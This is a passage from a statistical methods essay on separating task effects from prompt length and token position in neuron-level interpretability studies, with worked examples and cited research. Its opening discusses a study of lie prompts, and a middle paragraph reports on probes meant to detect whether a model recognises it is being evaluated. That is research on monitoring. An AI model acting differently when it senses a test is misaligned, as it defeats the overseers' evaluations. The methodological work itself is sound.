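Padding with visible filler equalises the lengths without discarding any prompts. *Rift*, a study of deception with longer lie prompts, tried this on 20 geographical facts in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, repeating "Note:" before each honest prompt until it was as long as the corresponding lie prompt. The padding raised the study's measure, which is based on the rank of the hidden states, from 0.160 to 0.179 for honest prompts, compared with 0.238 for lie prompts. Length accounted for about a quarter of the original gap, and the lie prompt still had the higher value in all 20 pairs. This result better supports the conclusion that the gap isn't only about length than the paper's conclusion that it is about deception, because the lie prompts still contained role-play instructions and the honest ones now contained a string of filler.

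Filler can change how a model handles a task. In *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time*, Jang, Yang and Augenstein (2025) inserted spaces, line breaks, full stops and other filler into multiple-choice questions. This raised the accuracy of one small model, SmolLM2-1.7B-Instruct, by up to 12.4 percentage points. More than 64 padding tokens severely reduced accuracy in every model except Llama-3.1-8B. In mathematics tests, filler after the final "Answer:" did much more harm than filler before it. Filler at the end of a prompt also means that a last-token reading is taken from a filler token.

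Hiding the filler with an attention mask is not a good solution either. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) found that accuracy fell on long inputs even when the extra tokens were whitespace or were masked. Liu retested this by having models find a code hidden in up to 32,000 tokens of filler. At 32,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-1.5B found the code in 96 to 99 per cent of trials when neutral filler was visible, but in 48 to 54 per cent when the same filler was masked. The type of visible filler also mattered. On a knowledge test, the same model scored 59.1 per cent without padding, 57.5 with about 4,000 tokens of neutral text, and 36.0 with the same amount of whitespace.

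These inputs were far longer than most prompts in a neuron study, so the losses may be much smaller on shorter prompts. But masked filler has a more basic weakness as a control for position, because it raises the position indices of later tokens without raising the number of tokens they can attend to. The unit that Yu and colleagues studied in Mistral-7B seemed to follow a token's place under the causal mask, and masked filler would probably not equalise the activation of such a unit between prompt families.

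If padding is necessary, it should probably be visible, ordinary text placed before the task, in both families and in more than one version. *RoutePrism* (2026), a study of memory in AI agents, tried two forms of neutral padding and found similar differences between its conditions with each. But the shorter family still needs more filler to reach the same length. A 12-token possession question needs 26 tokens of filler to reach 38, and a mean over the whole prompt would then mostly describe the filler. Filler before the task also moves the task to later positions, which researchers can use as a separate control.

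Cutting long prompts is easier but often removes part of the task. The first 12 tokens of the baker problem end at "18 more after", before any question. The last 12 are "boxes before closing. How many boxes did she have left?", which contain no numbers. Truncation suits contrasts such as sentences versus strings of non-words, where even a fragment belongs to its condition. In a decoder-only model, cutting the end of a prompt is equivalent to reading the full prompt's activations at an earlier token, since later tokens can't affect earlier activations.

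### When equal lengths are not enough

Two prompts can have the same total length but put the decisive word in different places. In the earlier addition and subtraction templates, the operation word comes near the start of one and near the end of the other, but matching by length would keep every prompt. The remedy is to also match the read site's position and its distance from the decisive word. *RoutePrism* did something similar in one control, using a shared beginning and ending to align both the start of the question and the total length. With existing datasets, each extra requirement leaves fewer prompts.

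Layout can also remain a confound after prompts are matched by length. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) studied probes meant to detect whether a model is processing a test or an ordinary request. The median length was 248 characters for the tests and 113 for the requests, so Devbunova selected 1,076 requests with nearly the same length distribution as the tests. A probe trained on the matched sets still relied on format. When Devbunova rewrote ordinary requests in the style of a test, the probe classified 94.5 per cent of them as tests. Changing only the tone to an academic one had almost no effect. Devbunova matched the prompts by characters, so token counts may still have differed, but the rewriting results suggest that layout was the main cue. Training on tests and ordinary requests in both formats reduced the error on rewritten requests to 7.2 per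 cent.

The prompts kept after matching may be unusual for their task. Short arithmetic problems tend to have a single step, and long possession questions may involve several people and objects. In the example, the 20 short arithmetic prompts are a fifth of their family but half of the matched set. Suppose a neuron responds only to arithmetic with several steps, and the problems with several steps are the long ones. Its difference would be 0.8 on all the prompts but 0.5 on the matched set. If the matched set contained only short problems, the difference would be zero, and the neuron would look just like P. So a difference that disappears after matching doesn't prove that a neuron is positional.

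If the families' lengths don't overlap, there are no pairs to keep, and no reanalysis of the same last-token readings can separate task from position without assumptions about how activations change with length. Wider bins would only pair prompts that still differ in length. The researcher has to write new prompts or change the positions of the existing ones.

### Reporting the match

A significance test on prompt length is a poor way to show that two families match. Sassenhagen and Alday (2016), in *A common misapplication of statistical inference*, looked at 86 articles in a neurolinguistics journal that reported known properties of their materials or participants. Fifty-eight of them ran significance tests on these properties, and 47 of those took a non-significant result as evidence of a match. Such a test is meant for inferring whether two larger populations differ, but a neuron's score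 depends only on the prompts in the study. Matching can also make a difference non-significant just by shrinking the sample, as *A review of the use of propensity score diagnostics* warns about medical research. For example, if the mean lengths are 30 and 27 tokens and the standard deviation is 10, $p$ is about 0.04 with 100 prompts per family and about 0.18 with 40.

The standardised difference doesn't have this flaw. Austin (2009), in *Balance diagnostics for comparing the distribution of baseline covariates between treatment groups*, recommends it for matched groups of patients. For prompt lengths, it is

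$$d = \frac{\bar\ell_A - \bar\ell_B}{\sqrt{(s_A^2 + s_B^2)/2}}$$

where $\bar\ell_A$ and $\bar\ell_B$ are the mean lengths and $s_A^2$ and $s_B^2$ are their variances. In the example above, $d$ is 0.3 with either sample size. Some researchers treat 0.1 as the point where an imbalance becomes meaningful, though Austin notes that there is no consensus and that the threshold should depend on how strongly the property affects the outcome. For comparison, an AUROC of 0.665, as in Nabi's matched set, corresponds to a $d$ of about 0.6 if lengths are normally distributed with equal spread.

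Two prompt families can have the same mean length but share no lengths, as in the example with 40 tokens in one family and 20 or 60 in the other, where $d$ is zero. A paper should therefore show both length distributions, in tokens, and give the score of a nonlinear classifier that uses only length. It should report these before and after matching, along with the number of prompts in each family and a description of the discarded prompts.

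If a neuron drops off the list after matching, the cause may be the control for length or just the smaller sample. Scoring the neurons again on a random, unmatched subset of the same size helps to tell these apart. With 40 random prompts per family, P would still have an expected difference of 0.6 and a $t$ of about 6.6, but with 40 matched prompts per family both are zero, so the smaller sample can't be why P drops off.

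## Subtracting what a neuron does at each position

Matching by length discarded 60 per cent of the 200 prompts in the arithmetic example. A researcher can instead keep them all and subtract the effect of position. The example has 100 arithmetic prompts (family A), 80 of which end after token 40, and 100 possession prompts (family B), 20 of which do. Neuron P responds only to position, neuron T only to the task, and neuron M gains 0.5 from each.

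### Comparing within position ranges

The simplest calculation is stratification, in which the researcher divides the read positions into ranges, compares the families within each range, and averages the differences. Two ranges are enough here, one up to token 40 and one after it. M averages 1.0 on arithmetic and 0.5 on possession among the long prompts, and 0.5 and 0 among the short ones. The difference is 0.5 in both ranges, which is M's true response to the task. P's difference is 0 in both ranges, and T's is 1.

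With real data the ranges will disagree, so the average needs weights. Nygaard, Rødland and Hovig (2015), in *Methods that remove batch effects while retaining group differences*, give the standard ones. They were writing about gene-activity measurements that laboratories process in batches, where a difference between batches can pass for a difference between groups of patients. With position ranges in place of batches, the formula is

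$$\hat\Delta = \frac{\sum_k w_k\left(\bar a_{A,k} - \bar a_{B,k}\right)}{\sum_k w_k}, \qquad w_k = \frac{n_{A,k}\,n_{B,k}}{n_{A,k}+n_{B,k}}$$

where $n_{A,k}$ is the number of prompts from family A in range $k$. A range with 80 prompts from one family and 20 from the other has a weight of 16. An even split of 50 and 50 would have a weight of 25, and a range with prompts from only one family has a weight of zero, because it offers nothing to compare.

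The weights also measure how much the imbalance reduces precision. If a neuron's activations have variance $\sigma^2$ within each range, the variance of $\hat\Delta$ is $\sigma^2/\sum_k w_k$, or $\sigma^2/32$ in the example. A study with 64 prompts per family and no difference in length would be equally precise. Matching left 40 per family, so stratification recovers some of the lost precision but not all of it. The ranges must be narrow for the same reason as length bins.

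### Regression on task and position together

Regression estimates both effects at once. For prompt $i$, let $a_i$ be 1 if the prompt is arithmetic and 0 if it is about possession, and let $l_i$ be 1 if it ends after token 40 and 0 otherwise. The model is

$$n_i = \alpha + \beta a_i + \gamma l_i + \varepsilon_i$$

where $\beta$ is the effect of the task at a given position, $\gamma$ is the effect of position for a given task, and $\varepsilon_i$ is whatever the model leaves unexplained. Least squares chooses values that reproduce two observed differences exactly, the one between the families and the one between long and short prompts.

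For M, the difference between the families is 0.8. The long prompts average 0.9 (80 of them at 1.0 and 20 at 0.5) and the short ones 0.1, so that difference is 0.8 too. The share of long prompts is 0.6 higher in family A than in family B, and the share of arithmetic prompts is 0.6 higher among the long prompts than among the short. Therefore

$$\beta + 0.6\gamma = 0.8, \qquad 0.6\beta + \gamma = 0.8$$

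and the only solution is $\beta = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.5$. The same steps give 0 and 1 for P, and 1 and 0 for T.

Regression with a separate indicator for each range gives the same $\beta$ as the weighted average above, but it also lets a researcher add other properties of the prompt, such as the number of sentences or the distance from the operation word to the read site.

A single task coefficient can still hide how a neuron's response to the task varies with prompt length. Suppose another neuron, Q, has activation 1 on arithmetic prompts that end after token 40 and 0 on everything else. Its two observed differences are both 0.8, so it satisfies the same two equations as M, and regression again returns 0.5 and 0.5. But M responds to arithmetic equally at all lengths, while Q doesn't respond to short arithmetic prompts at all. Adding an interaction term, $\delta a_i l_i$, distinguishes the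 two neurons. So does reporting the task difference separately for short and long prompts, which is 0.5 and 0.5 for M and 0 and 1 for Q.

### When every arithmetic prompt is long

Now suppose that all the arithmetic prompts end after token 40 and none of the possession prompts do. Then $a_i = l_i$ for every prompt, and both equations for M become $\beta + \gamma = 1$. Either a task effect of 1 with no position effect or a position effect of 1 with no task effect fits perfectly. P, T and M all activate at 1 on every arithmetic prompt and 0 on every possession prompt, so no calculation from these activations can distinguish them.

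Software may print an answer anyway. Some programs drop one of the two variables, which attributes the whole difference to the other. Others return the solution with the smallest coefficients, which would be 0.5 and 0.5 for all three neurons. If the separation is nearly complete, with 98 long prompts in one family and 2 in the other, the equations have a single solution, but the estimate of $\beta$ is still imprecise, equivalent to one from about 8 prompts per family without the confound.

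### Token count as a straight line

Researchers often put the token count itself into the regression instead of a set of ranges. This assumes that each extra token changes the activation by the same amount, which is wrong for a neuron that switches on at one position.

For example, suppose family A has 20 prompts of 20 tokens, 60 of 50 tokens and 20 of 80 tokens, while family B has 60, 20 and 20 prompts of those lengths. P averages 0.8 on A and 0.4 on B. A regression on task and token count reduces the difference between families from 0.4 to about 0.18, so nearly half of a purely positional difference remains and looks like a task effect. Using an indicator for each length instead of token count reduces the difference to zero.

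In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco fitted a straight line against the prompt's token count for each of the 2,560 values in Qwen3-4B's hidden state at the last prompt token, then subtracted the line's prediction. A classifier that predicted from the hidden state whether the model's code would pass its tests then had an AUROC of 0.842, down from 0.881. This subtraction would leave any curved effect of length in place, but such an effect can't explain much of the classifier's performance here, because length alone was a much weaker predictor.

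For individual units, the closest work to a regression on task and length appears to be a conference poster by Yang, Cao and colleagues (2026), *Sparse Computational Components Contribute Disproportionately to Hierarchical Processing in Language Models*. They looked for units that follow sentence structure in Chinese versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3. They first used frequency tagging, which *Hierarchical Frequency Tagging Probe (HFTP)* (2025) had applied to MLP neurons in six models, to select units whose activations rise and fall at the rate at which phrases or sentences recur in the text. They then used linear regression to test whether each candidate followed syntactic depth (how deeply a word is nested in the sentence) after controlling for token length. 1,337 units in Llama 2 and 1,681 in Llama 3 qualified, under 0.4 per cent of each model.

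The second step, the length control, was worthwhile because a unit that only counts tokens since the last sentence boundary would also have the right rhythm. But the poster doesn't report how many candidates this control eliminated, which would be the most useful figure. Removing the qualifying units brought reading-comprehension accuracy close to chance, while removing random units from the same layers did no significant harm. However, removing position units could also bring accuracy close to chance.

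### The error of using the task prompts as the baseline

There is a tempting shortcut. The researcher averages a neuron's activation at each position over all the task prompts, subtracts that average from every reading, and compares the families afterwards. P's difference correctly goes to zero, but real task effects shrink as well. Wherever one family has more prompts than the other, the average at that position already contains part of the task effect. For T the steps are:

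1. After token 40 there are 80 arithmetic prompts with an activation of 1 and 20 possession prompts with an activation of 0, so the baseline is 0.8. Up to token 40 it is 0.2.
2. Subtracting the baseline leaves 0.2 on each long arithmetic prompt and 0.8 on each short one. Family A's mean is $0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.32$.
3. The possession prompts become −0.8 if long and −0.2 if short, so family B's mean is $0.2 \times (-0.8) + 0.8 \times (-0.2) = -0.32$.
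4. The difference is 0.64, although T's response to the task is 1.0 at every length.

M's response falls from 0.5 to 0.32 in the same way. When the families are the same size, the remaining difference is $\beta(1-R^2)$, where $R^2$ is the share of the variance in the task labels that the position ranges explain (0.36 here). If every arithmetic prompt is long and every possession prompt is short, $R^2$ is 1 and T's difference disappears. The researcher would then conclude that length explained everything, even though the calculation would give the same result for any neuron.

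Nygaard and colleagues describe the same error in gene research, where subtracting each batch's average is common. They add that with three or more groups, the subtraction can create differences between groups that are really alike. The error occurs because the subtraction removes position from the activations but leaves it in the task labels. Regressing the activations on position and task together avoids this. Di Cicco's adjustment left out whether the code passed, so some of the fall from 0.881 to 0.842 may be correctness signal that was correlated with length. The bias is probably small, since length and correctness were only weakly related.

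A related mistake estimates the difference correctly but understates its uncertainty. The researcher estimates the position effects in a proper regression, subtracts them, and then runs an ordinary $t$-test on the adjusted activations without accounting for the adjustment. In the arithmetic example, the data have the precision of 64 prompts per family, but the test would treat them as having the precision of 100. Its $t$ would be too high by a factor of $\sqrt{50/32} = 1.25$, and adding more prompts with the same imbalance would not fix this. Nygaard and colleagues reanalysed an experiment comparing a multiple sclerosis drug with a generic version, where several batches contained only one of the two. Adjusting for batch before testing gave 2,011 genes that differed, while including batch in the test itself gave 11.

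*On the Use of Residuals as Dependent Variables* (2022), an article on accounting research, warns that using the residuals from one regression as the dependent variable in a second biases both the coefficients and the standard errors. According to *Overcoming the impacts of two-step batch effect correction on gene expression estimation*, the second step can understate or exaggerate significance, depending on how the groups are distributed across batches. The safe course is to leave the activations unadjusted and include position in the regression that tests for a task effect.

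Classifiers need one more precaution, which is to fit the confound regression on the training data alone. Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018), in *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, tried to predict a person's gender from brain scans while controlling for brain size. When they regressed brain size out of the whole dataset before training, some classifiers did significantly worse than chance. They fixed this by fitting the regression separately within each training set and applying it to the held-out scans, as Di Cicco later did with token counts. They also found that selecting a balanced subset made accuracy too high, because it tended to remove the cases that were hardest to classify. Matching prompts by length could inflate a classifier's accuracy in the same way.

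### A baseline from neutral text

The shortcut works if the baseline comes from text that has nothing to do with either task. The researcher runs neutral text through the model and computes each neuron's mean $\mu_u(k)$ and standard deviation $\sigma_u(k)$ at each position or range of positions $k$. A reading $n_u$ taken at position $k$ in a task prompt becomes

$$z_u = \frac{n_u - \mu_u(k)}{\sigma_u(k)}$$

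and the researcher compares the mean of $z_u$ between the families. A value of 2 means that the activation is two standard deviations above what is normal for that neuron at that position.

In the example, subtracting the baseline is enough to tell T and P apart. T is off in neutral text at every position, so its baseline is 0 and its difference stays at 1.0. P's baseline is 0 up to token 40 and 1 after it, which matches its activation exactly, so its difference is 0. The table compares the methods for all four neurons.

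| Neuron | Raw difference | Difference up to token 40 | Difference after token 40 | Regression, task effect | Baseline from task prompts | Baseline from neutral text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| T | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.64 | 1.0 |
| M | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.5 |
| Q | 0.8 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.8 |

A neutral baseline works even when the families share no lengths, because neutral text provides readings at every position. However, it assumes that position affects a neuron in the same way in neutral text and in task prompts. Q violates this assumption. Its difference of 0.8 depends on this mixture of long and short arithmetic prompts. With only long prompts, the method would give 1.0 and would not show that short problems are different.

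Dividing by the standard deviation can make scores undefined or misleading. P never varies at a given position, and T never varies in neutral text, so both have a $\sigma_u(k)$ of zero and an undefined $z_u$. Real neurons are rarely that extreme, but one that almost never fires in ordinary text can get an enormous score from a tiny response. Setting a minimum value for $\sigma_u(k)$ prevents this. The standard deviation can also differ between positions, so equal responses at token 20 and token 50 can get unequal scores. It is sensible to publish the difference both with and without the division.

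The neutral text should open with the same tokens as the task prompts. When Ruscio and colleagues replaced the embedding of the beginning-of-text token in Llama-3.2-3B, the positional signal that reaches attention through the residual stream fell by 40 per cent, measured at the earliest positions. A baseline from excerpts without that token could therefore be wrong at every position. An error in the baseline at one position affects every task prompt read there, so adding task prompts doesn't average it away. With 500 neutral texts, the standard error of the baseline mean at each position is about 4 per cent of the neuron's standard deviation.

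### Position and context as separate parts

How well a neutral baseline works depends on how much of the activation is a positional part that stays the same from text to text. Song and Zhong's *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* has some evidence on this for hidden states. They split the vector at position $t$ of text $c$ into four parts:

$$h_{c,t} = \mu + \mathrm{pos}_t + \mathrm{ctx}_c + \mathrm{resid}_{c,t}$$

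With $C$ texts of $T$ tokens each, the parts are

$$\mu = \frac{1}{CT}\sum_{c,t} h_{c,t}, \qquad \mathrm{pos}_t = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c} h_{c,t} - \mu, \qquad \mathrm{ctx}_c = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} h_{c,t} - \mu$$

and the residual is what remains. The same split works for a single neuron. Suppose its activation is 1 and then 3 at two positions of one text, and 2 and then 8 at the same positions of another. The overall mean is 3.5. The position parts are −2 and 2, and the context parts are −1.5 and 1.5. Adding these up predicts 0 and 4 for the first text and 3 and 7 for the second, so each prediction is off by 1. That residual is the part that no subtraction of position averages can remove, because the second position raises the activation by 2 in one text and by 6 in the other.

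Song and Zhong compare their split to a two-way analysis of variance, which is regression on two sets of categories. They can use plain averages because every text has a reading at every position, so position and text can't be confounded. Last-token readings give only one position per prompt, so the researcher has to use regression.

They left out the first token and measured the size of the position part relative to the whole vector, minus the overall mean, as a ratio of matrix norms. On web text, this ratio averaged 0.84 across the layers of GPT-2 and 0.78 in BERT, both of which learn position vectors. It was 0.30 in BLOOM, which lowers attention scores with distance, and 0.14 in Llama 2, which uses rotary position embeddings. The low ratio in Llama 2 is somewhat reassuring for studies of rotary models, but an average over the whole hidden state is weak evidence about any one neuron, and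 figures from texts of up to 512 tokens may not hold for short prompts.

The evidence on whether neutral text can stand in for task prompts is mixed. When Song and Zhong ran BLOOM on random tokens and GPT-2 on computer code, the position parts still traced the same kind of smooth curve. But similar curves can have different values. In Llama 2, the relative size of the position part was 0.07 on Wikipedia text and 0.21 on code, so a baseline from Wikipedia might fit code prompts badly. Song and Zhong also report that the residual is not negligible, but they didn't study it closely.

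### Twenty baselines for each neuron

Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, built the most careful version of the neutral baseline so far. The model was OpenCoder-1.5B, an open model for writing code with 147,456 MLP neurons. Wilam wanted to know which of them respond to each of 188 elements of the Python language, such as the `for` loop or the built-in function `len`, and generated three kinds of prompt:

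- Set A contains the element in its normal role, such as an actual loop.
- Set B contains the same word in some other role, for instance inside a comment, a string or a longer name.
- Set C is ordinary code, generated without regard to any of the elements, and serves only as the baseline.

A program sampled the names, nesting, length and surrounding code at the rates found in about 250,000 public Python files. Each element had 720 prompts in set A and 720 in set B, and Wilam sampled everything twice to see how much the results change by chance. The read site is the first token of the element. Excluding elements whose first token varied too much between prompts left 169.

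A neuron's normal level depends on the kind of token as well as its position. Wilam therefore sorted tokens into four classes (keywords, identifiers, symbols, and line breaks or indents) and divided each prompt into fifths by length. This gave 20 baselines per neuron, each with a mean and standard deviation from set C. Wilam standardised every reading against the baseline for its class and fifth, then subtracted the average over set B from the average over set A. The 5 per cent of neurons with the largest differences (7,373 neurons) make up the list for that element.

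The choice of baseline affects which neurons are selected. Wilam repeated the selection with coarser baselines that merged some of the 20 groups. Depending on the merger, the new lists had a median overlap of 0.73 to 0.87 with the originals, compared with 0.05 for two random lists. At 0.73, about 2,000 of the 7,373 neurons are different. Redrawing the prompts also changes a list (the two `for` lists overlap by 0.87), but the coarser baselines changed the lists more than redrawing did for between 78 and 167 of the 169 elements. Token class mattered more than position. If a study's arithmetic prompts end in a number and its possession prompts end in a question mark, a baseline for each kind of token might therefore help more than one for each position.

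Wilam also tested the effect of length directly by adding code before the element. Across the 31 elements tested, a median of 2.4 per cent of an element's neurons were sensitive to this padding. Eight statements were far more sensitive, partly because of the method. In 54 to 98 per cent of cases, padding pushed the element into a later fifth of the prompt, so Wilam had been standardising padded and unpadded prompts with different baselines. The table shows the results when Wilam kept each element on its unpadded baseline.

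| Statement | Neurons sensitive to padding | With the baseline held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| `with` | 55% | 40% |
| `for` | 49% | 31% |
| `if` | 47% | 31% |
| `while` | 36% | 19% |
| `from … import` | 31% | 16% |
| `assert` | 21% | 14% |
| `del` | 10% | below 5% |
| `return` | 8% | below 5% |

The median fall was 41 per cent. The remainder could be a response to absolute position or to the added code, and the test can't distinguish them. Even so, the overall pattern across neurons was fairly stable. For `with`, the lowest cosine similarity between results at different padding levels was 0.97 with a fixed baseline, up from 0.79. Wilam advises against comparing the results for these statements between prompts of different lengths.

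Wilam set the listed neurons to zero and measured how much the model's loss rose, compared with removing random neurons, at places where Python's grammar determines the next token. For neurons selected with the 20 baselines, the median rise over 16 elements was 0.40 nats, which divides the probability of the correct token by about 1.5. For neurons selected with a single baseline for all tokens and positions, the rise was 0.73 nats, a factor of about 2.1. The single baseline seems to have found the more important neurons, but this result is easy to misread.

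Wilam explains this by proposing that the finer baselines leave out neurons whose activations are high only because of the token's position, and that ablation does more damage when it removes large activations. This is plausible and fits Bau and colleagues' finding that position units were among the most important in their translation models. But Wilam didn't check what the extra neurons respond to. They could just as well respond to token class, which made more difference to the lists. Either way, a larger loss after ablation isn't a reason to prefer the list that produced it.

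The study covers one model and one programming language, and half of its prompts have 55 tokens or fewer. Wilam lists repeating the experiment on a second model as future work. The results also depend on the mix of prompts. Giving different weights to names, nesting and the other recorded properties changed the results a median of 2.3 times as much as redrawing the prompts did.

The fifths measure relative position, which is their most important limit in a study of prompt length. Token 27 of a 30-token prompt and token 90 of a 100-token prompt are both in the last fifth, so they share a baseline. P is off at the first and on at the second, so subtracting the shared baseline would not remove its false difference. Wilam used fifths so that prompts of 2 to 313 tokens could all contribute to every baseline, and this does little harm in that study because sets A and B have similar lengths. For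 the `for` loop, set A has equal numbers of prompts at the three levels of padding and set B has 175, 262 and 283, so a neuron that responded only to the level of padding could show a false difference of at most 0.09 of its range. If one family's prompts are much longer than the other's, the baselines have to be computed by absolute position. This is easy with prompts of 12 to 38 tokens, since every neutral text of 38 tokens supplies a reading at each of the 27 positions from 12 to 38.

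## Moving the same task to other positions

Length matching and baselines both depend on where the prompts end. If every arithmetic prompt ends after token 40 and no possession prompt does, no prompts can be matched by length, and regression cannot uniquely separate the effects of task and position. A researcher can avoid this problem by moving or rearranging a fixed piece of text and seeing which neurons' activations change.

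| Control | What stays the same | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix: neutral text before the task | The task's words and the distances between them | Absolute position, the earlier text, the distance to the first token |
| Crossed: both tasks at every read position | As above, with the same read positions for both families | As above, with more added text for the shorter task |
| Index shift: new position indices, no new text | Every token, and how many tokens each one can attend to | The indices only |
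| Reordering: sentences in another order | Length, most of the wording and the answer | The position of each sentence and its distance from the read site |
| Word shuffle: words in random order | Length and vocabulary | Grammar and meaning, so the task is lost |

### Neutral text before the task

The 38-token baker problem ends at token 68 when a 30-token passage about a river comes before it. Neuron P, which switches on after token 40, goes from 0 to 1, while neuron T stays at 1.

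If only one passage is placed before the task, and it is about rivers, a change in a neuron's activation could also be a response to rivers. Wilam's padding check on Python code had the same problem, because the effect of position could not be separated from the effect of the added text. Using many unrelated passages at each length addresses this. If a neuron's activation changes by the same amount after passages of the same length about rivers, chess and tax law, position is the likelier cause.

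Whether a passage is neutral depends on the task. Opening hours and prices aren't neutral before an arithmetic problem, because a neuron that responds to numbers may still be active when the problem begins. Stories about people and their belongings aren't neutral before a possession question for the same reason. Using the same passages for both families helps, because any effect they have equally on both cancels when the researcher compares the families, though not when the researcher compares early positions with late ones.

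In a model without a beginning-of-text token, adding a prefix also changes which token comes first. The first word of the baker problem is no longer the first token, and the extreme activations that occur at the first token move to the prefix. This can change later tokens for reasons unrelated to the task. Starting every version with the same fixed token avoids this. Any average of activations over tokens should include only the task's own tokens.

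A line break between the prefix and the task can help distinguish neurons that track absolute position from neurons that track position within a line. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, has features that count characters since the last line break. With the break, the task always starts at the beginning of a line, so a neuron that tracks this count should have the same activation wherever the task is in the text. The activation of a neuron that tracks absolute position should still change. The test is worth running both with and without the break.

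Finally, the model has to be able to do the task at every position. If it gets the baker problem wrong after a long prefix, T's activation may have fallen only because the model stopped doing the arithmetic. Reporting accuracy at each position shows where this could have happened.

### Every task at every position

If prompts from the two families differ in length, they need prefixes of different lengths so that their final tokens fall at the same position. With the same 30-token passage before both, the baker problem ends at token 68 and the 12-token question about the key ends at token 42, so a neuron that switches on at token 50 still separates them. Prefixes of 0 and 30 tokens for the baker problem, and 26 and 56 for the question, make both tasks end at token 38 in the short condition and token 68 in the long one.

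In this crossed design, each task appears equally often at each position, so task and position are no longer correlated, even if every arithmetic prompt in the original study was long. The table gives the predicted mean activations for the three neurons of the running example and for neuron Q, which fires only on arithmetic after token 40.

| Neuron | Arithmetic, short | Arithmetic, long | Possession, short | Possession, long | Task effect | Position effect | Interaction |
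|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| T | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| M | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Q | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Write $\bar a_{A,S}$ for the mean on arithmetic at the short position, $\bar a_{B,L}$ for the mean on possession at the long one, and so on. The last three columns are

$$\text{task} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(\bar a_{A,S}-\bar a_{B,S}) + (\bar a_{A,L}-\bar a_{B,L})\right]$$

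$$\text{position} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(\bar a_{A,L}-\bar a_{A,S}) + (\bar a_{B,L}-\bar a_{B,S})\right]$$

$$\text{interaction} = (\bar a_{A,L}-\bar a_{B,L}) - (\bar a_{A,S}-\bar a_{B,S})$$

The first two are main effects, which average over the other factor. The interaction is how much the task difference changes between positions. It is best read first, because a large interaction makes the main effects misleading. As in the regression, M and Q have the same main effects, and only the interaction distinguishes them.

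An interaction between task and position can appear in a neuron's activation even when their effects simply add up in its input. Suppose arithmetic adds 1 to the input, a late position adds 1, and a constant subtracts 1.5. If the activation function turns negative values into zero, the activation is 0.5 on late arithmetic and 0 everywhere else, the same pattern as Q's. Recording the input as well as the activation distinguishes this case from one where task and position already interact in the input.

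Two positions are too few to test some neurons, such as the oscillatory ones in OPT. A neuron that is active only between tokens 41 and 60 is inactive at both 38 and 68, so testing it at those two positions would wrongly suggest that its activation doesn't depend on position. Testing at four or five unevenly spaced positions is much safer, and these should cover the range used in the original study.

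A simple analysis subtracts the short reading from the long one for each prompt. The position effect is the average of these differences, with each family weighted equally, and the interaction is the gap between the families' averages. Subtracting within prompts also removes a lot of noise, because anything peculiar to a prompt affects both of its readings. The sample size is the number of prompts, not readings. With two families, a hundred prompts per family at five positions give 1,000 readings but only 200 independent prompts, and fewer if many share a template.

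### Shifting the indices without adding text

In a model with learned position vectors, a researcher can move a prompt without adding a word. An index shift of $k$ changes the starting vector from $e_j + p_j$ to

$$h_j^{(0)} = e_j + p_{j+k}$$

so a 12-token question can carry the position vectors for tokens 101 to 112. There is no filler to worry about, and each token can attend to exactly as many others as before.

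Sinha, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2022), in *The Curious Case of Absolute Position Embeddings*, used this method to test whether models with learned position vectors treat a sentence the same way wherever it starts, and found that they mostly do not. In a test of grammatical judgement, every model except RoBERTa did much worse on shifted sentences. GPT-2 gave more than 70 per cent of the sentences their highest probability when they were not shifted. OPT models with up to 30 billion parameters also lost accuracy on most question-answering tasks, and the larger models lost more.

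All the models did poorly when every token's position index moved. Results improved when the start token kept its usual index and only the rest moved, and improved again when a marker that normally separates texts came before the sentence. Without such steps, part of the apparent effect of position comes from a missing or misplaced start token.

Training can remove a model's sensitivity to shifts in position index. *SHAPE* (2021) shifted positions at random during training so that a model with absolute positions would rely more on relative ones. If an index shift has little effect, the reason may therefore be how the model was trained, so the method needs checking on each model.

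With rotary encoding, the same shift doesn't change any neuron's activation, including P's. Attention scores depend on two positions only through their difference, which stays the same when both move by $k$. The scores in the first layer are therefore unchanged, so what that layer adds to the residual stream is unchanged too, and the same reasoning applies to each later layer. A researcher who shifts the indices in Llama or Qwen and finds that a candidate neuron's activation stays the same has learned nothing about that neuron. *Multi-Head Low-Rank Attention* (2026) proves the same invariance and notes that a further linear map after the rotation generally breaks it, so unusual attention designs need to be checked separately.

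In *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025) shifted three short texts by up to 10 positions. This had a negligible effect on the next-token predictions of Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi models. GPT-2's probabilities changed more, but its top prediction stayed the same under moderate shifts.

*A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test, which gave 33 public models 3,000 items each on tasks such as copying words, adding small numbers and looking up values in a list. Twelve models used learned position vectors, 16 used rotary encoding, and five used ALiBi, which lowers attention scores in proportion to distance.

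| What moved | Learned position vectors | Rotary or ALiBi |
|---|---|---|
| All indices, by 256 | 70 to 100 per cent of answers changed, and accuracy fell by 13 to 52 points | Accuracy changed by at most 0.03 points |
| Only the part after an opening passage, by 64 | Answers changed | Answers changed, with significant accuracy changes in nearly all models |

The second row describes an easy mistake, which is to shift some tokens while the rest keep their old indices. This increases the distance between the two groups, and rotary models respond to distance. The method that helped Sinha and colleagues keeps the start token fixed and shifts everything else, so on a rotary model it would test the effect of distance from the first token.

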